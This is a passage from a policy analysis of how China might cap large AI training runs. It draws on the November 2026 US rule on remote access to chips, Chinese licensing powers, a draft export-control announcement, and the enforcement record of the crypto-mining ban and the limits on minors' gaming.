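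#### What 12 million TPP buys

TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, which largely removes the problem of choosing a number format. The H100 scores 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to cross the limit, but only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s.

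Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives a rated speed of 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Over 90 days at an assumed 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at the limit could perform:

**7.5 × 10^17 × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP**

That much compute is less than a quarter of the European threshold and about 70 per cent of the earlier estimate for DeepSeek's V3. The same cluster would match V3's training compute in about 127 days and reach the European threshold in a little over a year. So the limit rules out a frontier run in any reasonable time, but a patient developer could still train a model that would have been among China's best at the end of 2024.

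The limit is on access at any one time, so it stops capacity from growing each year as it could under the delivery quota in the rule it replaces. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes that quota as an allowance of 26.9 million TPP of chips per recipient per calendar year. A recipient that kept its chips could have built up about 81 million TPP in three years, or roughly 5,100 H100s.

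Some related American limits use percentages. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centre operators in November to get 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies. A Federal Register text on chip exports limits a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. A percentage cap is easy to state, but the amount it allows grows with the total. Under Nvidia's condition, a site with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to Chinese customers, about 65 times the new limit.

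#### Whose use the rule adds up

The rule appears to add up the use of all covered customers at one data centre. Two unrelated Chinese start-ups using 400 H100s each would together put the centre over the limit. One start-up using 700 H100s at each of three independent centres might not trigger the rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a provision against splitting, under which "linked data centers" count as one if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. A developer that connected three centres for a single run might make them linked in this sense, but the centres' owners might not know about each other.

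The American rule uses a customer's ultimate parent to decide whether the customer is Chinese. Beijing would instead use the ultimate parent to add up everything a corporate group rents from all sellers. That would require a central register of customers, which the American rule doesn't create.

#### What providers must find out

The rule applies to suppliers that have "knowledge" of the restricted use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that this includes awareness of a high probability of such use, so a supplier can't protect itself by not checking. The supplier has to obtain the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls each customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before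 shipping.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers a data centre whose customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner or operator of chips that are already installed also needs permission if it starts using them for restricted access.

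The rule gives data centres that already gave covered customers significant access 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Beijing should be careful about copying this period, because a developer with a cluster in place could start a run when the rule came out and finish it before the deadline. A Chinese rule could give existing customers time to apply but require them to register any large run immediately.

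| Choice | American rule | What a Chinese cap would need |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 12 million TPP of access at one time | A limit on card-hours over time as well |
| Unit of counting | All covered customers at one data centre or linked centres | Everything one corporate group rents, from all sellers |
| Customer checks | Ownership, control and indirect beneficiaries | The same, plus checks on resellers |
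| Timing | A licence before supply or a change of use | Approval for the largest runs and reports for others |
| Pressure on the provider | Future access to American chips | The telecom licence and direct orders |

### Criticisms of the rule

Lawyers dispute whether BIS has the authority to make parts of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. BIS can reply that the rule controls what happens to chips, and that a change to a prohibited use counts as a transfer. This argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips that a foreign company bought lawfully years ago.

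BIS also says that a 2023 control already covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the compute. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Beijing could face the same objection if it announced a cap and then punished providers for contracts they had signed before the announcement.

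Another complaint is that the threshold is too low. WilmerHale expects it to affect more companies than the previous rule would have, and ChinaTalk notes that it also catches large inference services. One defence of a low threshold is that a developer can rent from several unconnected centres, so a limit near the size of a frontier run would catch almost nobody. Crossing the threshold also leads to an application, not an automatic refusal, but BIS will decide case by case and has not said what factors it will consider. ChinaTalk says BIS's licence processing times have risen sharply in recent years, and BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year.

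The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, could be large. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two biggest Chinese-linked sites in Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, whose short-video business depends on recommendations. To qualify, the computing must serve only such systems, and the supplier must file a report. But the same hardware can do other work, so BIS would have to verify how it is used as well as review the report. A Chinese cap that exempted inference would have the same problem.

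Weak enforcement is the hardest criticism to answer. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will apply the rule firmly, and cites the intermediary Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is under criminal investigation. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Every version of the model uses the same rule text, and about half the spread in the results comes from how much rented compute the rule reaches in practice.

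### Beijing's levers over licensed providers

Beijing has an advantage over Washington in enforcing a cap because MIIT licenses Chinese cloud providers directly and can send officials to their data centres, while BIS has to influence a data centre in Malaysia through its chip supplier. Most of the powers MIIT would use already exist for other purposes.

| Lever | What existing rules allow | What a cap would need |
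|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | MIIT checks the scope of the licence and receives an annual report | A duty to report large customers and refuse orders above the limit |
| Inspection | Officials inspect sites during licensing, and some cities check energy use | A clear right to count accelerators and examine usage records |
| Orders | Authorities can order providers to correct identity failures and to assist the police in certain cases | Power to order a pause of a named customer's cluster |
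| Summonses | Under the Cybersecurity Law, officials can call in a company's legal representative over a serious network security risk | A finding that a large run is such a risk, or a new ground |
| Suspension | Authorities can halt a business for serious identity failures | A rule that makes hosting an unapproved run an offence |

Most of the gaps in the right-hand column are the same. Nothing in the telecom or identity rules makes a large training run unlawful, so MIIT could not suspend a provider for hosting a properly registered customer's run.

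A ministry may not be able to fill the gap alone. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, only a law or the State Council, the central government's cabinet, can create a new national permit. Approval before each large run looks like a new permit, so it would probably need at least a State Council regulation or decision. MIIT could more easily issue its own rule requiring reports from its licensees, but that rule could impose only limited fines and would still need a basis in higher law, which the Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI might supply.

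The informal route is quicker: officials could summon the eight large sellers and tell them not to accept orders above a certain size without asking first. The companies would probably comply, as they did when Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips. But an unpublished instruction would leave smaller leasing firms unsure of the limit, and it would be weak evidence for a foreign government that wanted proof of a cap.

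The threat of suspension is most credible against smaller cloud providers. Suspending Alibaba Cloud would also cut off the shops, hospitals and government offices that use it, so Alibaba could reasonably doubt that MIIT would do it. An order to freeze one customer's cluster would be much easier to carry out, and providers already do this to customers who don't pay. Providers would probably want their contracts to allow a freeze when officials order it, to avoid claims for compensation.

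Provincial administrations license the sellers that operate in only one province, so an order to stop a tenant's run might have to come from them. If the provincial government has invested in the computing centre or promised it customers, local officials may be slow to stop the centre's largest tenant. MIIT would do better to keep decisions about the largest runs in Beijing.

### Registration before licensing

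Beijing can begin collecting information while it is still deciding what to restrict. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce published Announcement 48, a draft that proposes 40 additions to China's list of export-controlled technologies. ChinaTalk (2026) describes 14 of them as prohibitions and 26 as restrictions that would require a licence. The additions were open for comment for a month, but exporters had to start registering at once, including for exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that did this.

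Companies must register if they plan to sell or license a listed technology abroad, or put it under a foreign owner or controller. On the form, they enter the recipient, the user and the end use. The form also includes a question about exports without a contract, which may be meant to cover published models and code that companies share within a group. Exporters must decide for themselves whether such cases count.

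For AI, the proposed licence would apply to the core technology of a large model that meets any of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is at a "global leading level", meaning the world's top ten in a public evaluation of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

The draft FLOP test sets a Chinese compute threshold, but only for exporting models. A company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP and keeps it in China would not have to register it. As of October, the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. The parameter test already covers four models.

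ChinaTalk explains why the ministry might want both tests. Many Chinese models use only a small part of their network for each task, so they need less computing to train than their total size suggests, and a FLOP threshold alone would underrate them. Developers can avoid a parameter threshold by designing models with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to release large models before the rule is final.

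A cap on training could follow the same sequence. MIIT could require developers to register every run above a certain size immediately, study the results for a year, and then decide where to set the limit and which exceptions to allow. Developers would have the same incentive to start their biggest runs early, but registration would at least record them. A compute meter would in turn help the Commerce Ministry. If an exporter had trained its model only on rented machines and claimed to have used less than 10^26 FLOP, officials could check the claim against the group's card-hours.

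### Whether Beijing would want to

Most of the officials closest to the data have a reason to want more computing. Cities such as Xiamen subsidise rentals, and local governments with underused centres need tenants. The best customers are those who want thousands of accelerators for months, and an official whose results depend on keeping machines busy has little incentive to turn them away.

Providers would lose sales too. At the H20 rents quoted earlier, refusing the example run would cost its host more than 3 billion yuan. The large cloud groups might mind less if the cap applied only to rented compute, because it would restrict start-ups that compete with their models but not their in-house training, so their support for such a rule would be weak evidence that it was a good one.

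At the national level, the strongest objection to a cap is that China is behind. American controls already limit its supply of good chips, and few leaders would choose to add a domestic limit while their rivals trained larger models. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would mostly avoid this problem for now, since no released Chinese model is known to have reached it. The government could adopt one with little sacrifice, as a signal or as part of an agreement, but it would learn little about whether it was willing to hold to the cap until a Chinese developer wanted to exceed it.

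However, Beijing has acted fast when its leaders cared about the result, as it did in its campaigns against cryptocurrency mining and children's gaming. It has also acted fast in AI. Meta signed a deal in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and ChinaTalk recounts that a security review led to the deal being reversed. The October announcement required registration from the day it came out.

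These AI cases all served aims the leadership already had, such as keeping technology in China and relying less on foreign chips. A cap on training would conflict with one of those aims, so the cases are better evidence that Beijing could impose a cap quickly than that it would want to. Beijing could change its view after a serious accident with a Chinese model, or if Washington offered a matching limit. A chip shortage might have a similar effect sooner, because a government that rations accelerators among its favoured projects has to refuse large orders from everyone else.

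## How earlier limits on mining and gaming held up

Beijing banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and in 2019 and 2021 it restricted the hours that minors may play online games. Mining is physically similar to AI training, since both use buildings full of machines that run day and night. Gaming is the closer legal parallel, because licensed companies must check players' real names against a state system and enforce a limit in hours.

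### The ban on mining

In Bitcoin mining, computers race to solve a numerical puzzle. The winner adds the next block of transactions to a public record and receives new coins. A machine's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second. The hash rate of the whole network is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), or 10^18 guesses per second. China had about 46 per cent of the world's hash rate in April 2021. Its share was already falling sharply before the ban, according to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021).

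In May 2021 a financial stability committee under the State Council announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. Provinces acted within weeks. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that Sichuan identified 26 suspected mining projects in June and promised to close any it confirmed were mining.

In September, the NDRC and ten other authorities issued national rules that banned new mines and required existing ones to close in stages. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the ban also became a criterion for judging how well local governments save energy. That gave local officials a reason to close mines that some of them had attracted with tax breaks and cheap power.

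The notice added 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour to the electricity price of mines that were still closing down. Sichuan added 2 yuan to a commercial rate of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 yuan, which made power about four times as expensive.

Courts made the business riskier still by refusing to enforce mining contracts. In a case the Supreme People's Court published as an example in 2023, a company sued the operator of a computing centre over mining income lost in power cuts. The court held the contract void and dismissed the claim. In another case, a Beijing court alerted Sichuan's planning commission to the mines behind a contract dispute, and the mines were soon gone. Refusing to enforce contracts could also support a compute cap, since a developer might hesitate to prepay for a cluster if it couldn't sue when the cluster failed.

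### How officials found the machines

Some miners disguised their operations as cloud computing or data centre projects, according to Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”*. The campaign therefore included data centre inspections. In June 2022 Shanghai's economic and planning commissions told data centre operators to check their own facilities and their users, stop any mining, and sign a pledge not to take part in it. The city recorded the pledges in its public credit system and threatened to raise electricity prices for operators that broke them.

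Electricity use was the other obvious sign of mining. The NDRC asked local officials to investigate abnormal power use, and the state grid company reminded its provincial branches to remove miners, according to Hashrate Index's *Chinese Officials Make New Efforts to Shut Down Bitcoin Miners*.

Officials used network addresses to find much smaller operations. Most miners connect to a pool, a service that combines the work of many machines and shares out the rewards. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) explains that investigators can use these connections to locate a machine and then find the electricity account. Jiangsu province found about 4,500 addresses this way, a fifth of them at public institutions. Together they used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 2.4 kilowatts per address. A server with eight AI accelerators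 can draw four times as much.

The total was only 0.01 per cent of Jiangsu's electricity demand, so provincial power figures alone would not have revealed it. But the search also found little of the industry. Forkast's *China’s Zhejiang province busts covert crypto mining operations* puts the combined hash rate of the Jiangsu addresses at just over 0.01 EH/s, about 0.03 per cent of what researchers estimated for all of China that September. The big mines had been in places with cheap power, such as Sichuan, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia.

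In neighbouring Zhejiang, officials suspected mining at 184 addresses belonging to 77 public bodies. Inspections confirmed it at 119 addresses, belonging to 20 of the bodies, and the authorities penalised staff and confiscated the earnings. In November 2021 the NDRC told every province to deal severely with mining in the machine rooms of state-owned organisations, according to a prevention guide from a Guangdong higher education association.

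The owner of an address confirmed to be mining was not always responsible. After a warning from higher authorities, Peking University (2021) found that malware had caused most of the mining on its machines. Similarly, a regulator that detected an unexpected training job might find that someone had broken into the account.

Pressure on intermediaries may have saved officials much of the work of searching for miners. In October 2021 the mining pool AntPool said it would block connections from mainland addresses, and BTC.com, another large pool, began closing its mainland service. Bitmain, which makes mining machines, stopped delivering them to mainland customers.

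### How much mining came back

The best-known estimates of China's share of Bitcoin mining come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which used location data from several mining pools. Its *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the share dropped to zero in July and August 2021 and then jumped to 22 per cent in September. Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, has published more recent figures, including those in its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and a 2026 edition by Philpot.

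| Period | Estimate by | China's share | China's hash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Cambridge | 46% | Not given here |
| July and August 2021 | Cambridge | About 0% | About 0 EH/s |
| September 2021 | Cambridge | 22.3% | 30 EH/s |
| January 2022 | Cambridge | 21.1% | About 40 EH/s, calculated from the shares |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Hashrate Index | 14.1% | 145 EH/s |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Hashrate Index | 12.2% | 115 EH/s |

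The figure of zero is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge's researchers doubt that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. They think many miners never stopped, but used foreign proxy servers to hide their location during the summer and switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer. The use of proxies also explains why Germany and Ireland appeared to have sizeable shares of mining with hardly any known mines.

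Even so, the ban shut down a great deal of mining. The network's total hash rate fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, then recovered to 194 EH/s by 21 December, close to its level before the ban. Single-day readings are noisy, but proxies can't explain a drop of that size, because the total doesn't depend on where miners claim to be.

The latest figures also call for caution. Hashrate Index combines pool data with machine sales and mining software use, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, so its results are not directly comparable with Cambridge's. Luxor also sells services to miners. Nobody publishes a regional breakdown for China, although industry sources told TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) that brokers were shipping batches of machines to Xinjiang. Cambridge has since turned to surveys of mining companies, which are unlikely to reach illegal miners.

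If the figures are roughly right, China's hash rate nearly tripled between January 2022 and the third quarter of 2026, while its share of the world total fell by almost half. The number of machines may have grown less than the hash rate, because newer models are faster.

Philpot attributes some of the recent decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. China's hash rate fell by 21 per cent between the two Hashrate Index readings, compared with 11 per cent in the United States, which is consistent with that explanation. But Bitcoin's price had halved, and China may have had more old machines that were no longer profitable. Five years after the ban, China still had the world's third-largest mining industry.

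### The limits on minors' gaming

The rule that took effect in November 2019 allowed players under 18 an hour and a half of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and none between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. In a week without public holidays, the maximum fell from ten and a half hours to three.

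Game companies have to enforce the limit by verifying each player's name and age, recording their time online and ending the session when the time is up. The government has strong leverage over these companies because every game needs a licence before it can go on sale. A cap on card-hours would require cloud providers to do much the same for their customers.

The main independent evaluation is *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2023). It uses records of more than seven billion hours of play in China from Unity, whose software many small studios use to build games. The records cover 2.4 billion player profiles over 22 weeks, 11 before the 2019 rule and 11 after.

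The researchers counted play as heavy if a profile was active for more than four hours a day, six days a week. They decided in advance that only a doubling or halving of the odds of heavy play would matter in practice. Heavy play rose from 0.77 to 0.88 per cent of profiles in an average week, which multiplied the odds by 1.14. Average playing time also rose, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week.

They then followed 10,000 individual profiles to check whether a changing mix of players had hidden a fall in heavy play. They found no hidden fall, and the odds of heavy play for a given profile were 1.25 times as high under the rule. The sample included profiles that appeared to be in China before the rule but elsewhere afterwards, so it should have included some players who used a virtual private network (VPN) to disguise their location.

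Heavy play rose by more in Belgium, Poland, Sweden and several other countries that had made no such change, so the increases in China don't mean that the rule backfired. In a separate check around the stricter 2021 rule, average playing time also rose, from 1.29 to 1.51 hours.

#### How much the study can tell about minors

The data did not include players' ages. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4 per cent of playing time in its Chinese games in September 2020. If the share was similar in Unity's data, stopping all play by minors would have lowered the average from 1.64 hours to about 1.54. The average rose by more than that, so a small change in adults' habits could have hidden even perfect compliance.

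The definition of heavy play causes a similar problem. A teenager who cut back from 15 hours a week to three would have obeyed the 2021 rule exactly without affecting the count, because 15 hours didn't qualify as heavy play. Zendle and colleagues still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the rules had no large effect on heavy play across all ages in the games they studied.

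Those games came mostly from small companies, which may be the study's most useful detail for judging a compute cap. The data covered more than a million game identifiers, which the researchers suggest may have come from tens of thousands of companies. Small studios may be unable to run reliable age checks, and officials can't easily inspect so many of them. Children blocked by a large company could have moved to games from a small one, but the study could not test this.

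#### Company figures and borrowed accounts

Tencent's own figures look much better. The company reported that minors accounted for 0.7 per cent of playing time in its Chinese games in September 2021, the first month of the stricter rule. That share would be almost 90 per cent lower than a year earlier.

However, Tencent uses the account's registered identity to decide whether a player is a minor. If a 14-year-old plays on a grandparent's account, the time counts as adult play, so minors' reported share would fall whether children stopped playing or switched to adults' accounts. Tencent also had a reason to report success, because the government was pressing game companies hard at the time.

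It is unclear how many children borrow accounts. Zendle and colleagues call this a known loophole, and it would fit the slight increase in heavy play, since an account shared by two people shows more play. They also found that new installations fell by 7 per cent after the 2019 rule, which is evidence against minors having opened many new accounts, but not against their having borrowed existing ones.

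The equivalent for compute is a developer that trains through an affiliate or reseller with unused allowance. A cloud provider could then truthfully report that every registered customer had complied.

### How AI training differs

The table compares the two precedents with training runs large enough for a government to want to cap.

| Point | Mining | Minors' gaming | Large AI training runs | Effect on enforcement |
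|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Thousands of sites | Millions of players and thousands of companies | Probably dozens of developers | Easier, but each missed run matters more |
| Visibility | Connections to pools, and power use | Every session passes through the game company | Orders, bills and power use, but little outside traffic | Easier for rented clusters, harder for a developer's own |
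| Size of equipment | From one machine upwards | A phone | Thousands of accelerators on one fast network | Easier |
| Provider's incentive | Rent from miners | A small loss of playing time | A very large contract, or the provider's own model | Harder |
| Moving abroad | Ship or sell the machines | Use a VPN or a foreign game | Rent a foreign data centre | Depends largely on American controls |

**Number of actors.** The spending estimates given earlier imply that only about 22 developers could each rent 10,000 accelerators for training. Officials could know all of these companies by name, which they couldn't do with miners or teenage gamers. But if Beijing capped training because it thought models above a certain size were dangerous, a single developer that evaded the cap could defeat its purpose. The mining ban, by contrast, could save a lot of energy even if a tenth of miners carried on.

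**Visibility.** A cluster of 32,500 H100s, enough for the earlier example run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, would need about 41 megawatts at 10 kilowatts per eight-card server, almost four times the average power of all the illegal mining that Jiangsu found. But an inspector who finds a room full of mining machines can establish the offence from the machines alone, because they do little besides mine. Accelerators are normally legal, so the inspector would still have to establish whether their owner had exceeded the limit. Training also doesn't require contact with an outside service like a mining pool.

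**Size of equipment.** Underground miners survive partly by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines over many small sites. They can also switch off at short notice and lose only the income from that time. Frances (2026), in *Bitcoin News Today*, cites an estimate by the investment firm CoinShares that infrastructure costs $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt for mining and $8 million to $15 million for AI. At those prices, a hidden 41-megawatt AI site would cost between $330 million and $610 million. Better methods for training AI across several sites would reduce the regulator's advantage.

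Tencent could comply with the gaming rules without giving up much, because minors were a small part of its business. But a cloud provider that refused the example run on H100s would lose about 700 million yuan in rent, at the 10 yuan per card-hour assumed earlier. Higher electricity prices would also discourage training less than they discouraged mining. The example run would use about 88 million kilowatt-hours, so Sichuan's surcharge of 2 yuan would add 175 million yuan, a quarter of the rent, which a well-funded developer might accept. Beijing also wants more AI, whereas it described mining as contributing little to the economy.

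Miners quickly moved abroad. Between August 2021 and January 2022, the US hash rate grew from 43 to 71 EH/s. Kazakhstan had 18 per cent of the world total in August 2021, but power shortages and a crackdown on unregistered miners later reduced its share. Chinese AI developers could easily rent compute abroad until the United States restricted remote access in November 2026. If the United States enforces that rule, a Chinese cap will be harder to escape, but China would depend on a foreign government to keep enforcing it.

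Mining is probably the better guide to whether officials could find an unauthorised cluster, and gaming to whether registered customers would stay within a limit. Because large-scale training is concentrated, a cap on compute would be easier to enforce in both respects. The provider's incentive is the most serious difference that would make enforcement harder, particularly where the provider and the developer are the same company.

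### Early signs that a compute cap was failing

Officials would need records from before the cap to notice most failures. A year of data on card-hours by customer and electricity use by site would give them a baseline. They would also need to let independent researchers link usage to customer type. Otherwise, an evaluation could have the same problem as the gaming study, which could not separate the people under the limit from everyone else.

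- **Reported use collapses while the machines stay busy.** If large training rentals almost vanished in the first month but the same data centres drew as much power as before, customers had probably relabelled their jobs. China's apparent zero in the summer of 2021 is a reason to distrust such a sudden success.
- **Customers gather just below the limit.** Suppose the cap were 28 million H100 card-hours a year. Several young companies with 25 to 27 million each would be suspicious, especially if they shared an address or source of money.
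- **Business moves to small sellers.** Falling use at Alibaba and the other large clouds would mean little if leasing firms grew by the same amount. Officials should compare the two every month, because the small sellers are likely to have weaker checks.
- **Inference grows without more users.** A company might declare a cluster for inference and keep it fully occupied while sales of its model stayed flat. It could have an innocent reason, such as generating data, but it should be able to show the output.
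- **Developers release models that the records can't explain.** A model that matched foreign systems trained with far more compute than the developer had on record would justify an inquiry. Better algorithms might account for it, so officials would also want to check for rising payments to foreign data centres and undeclared machines at home.
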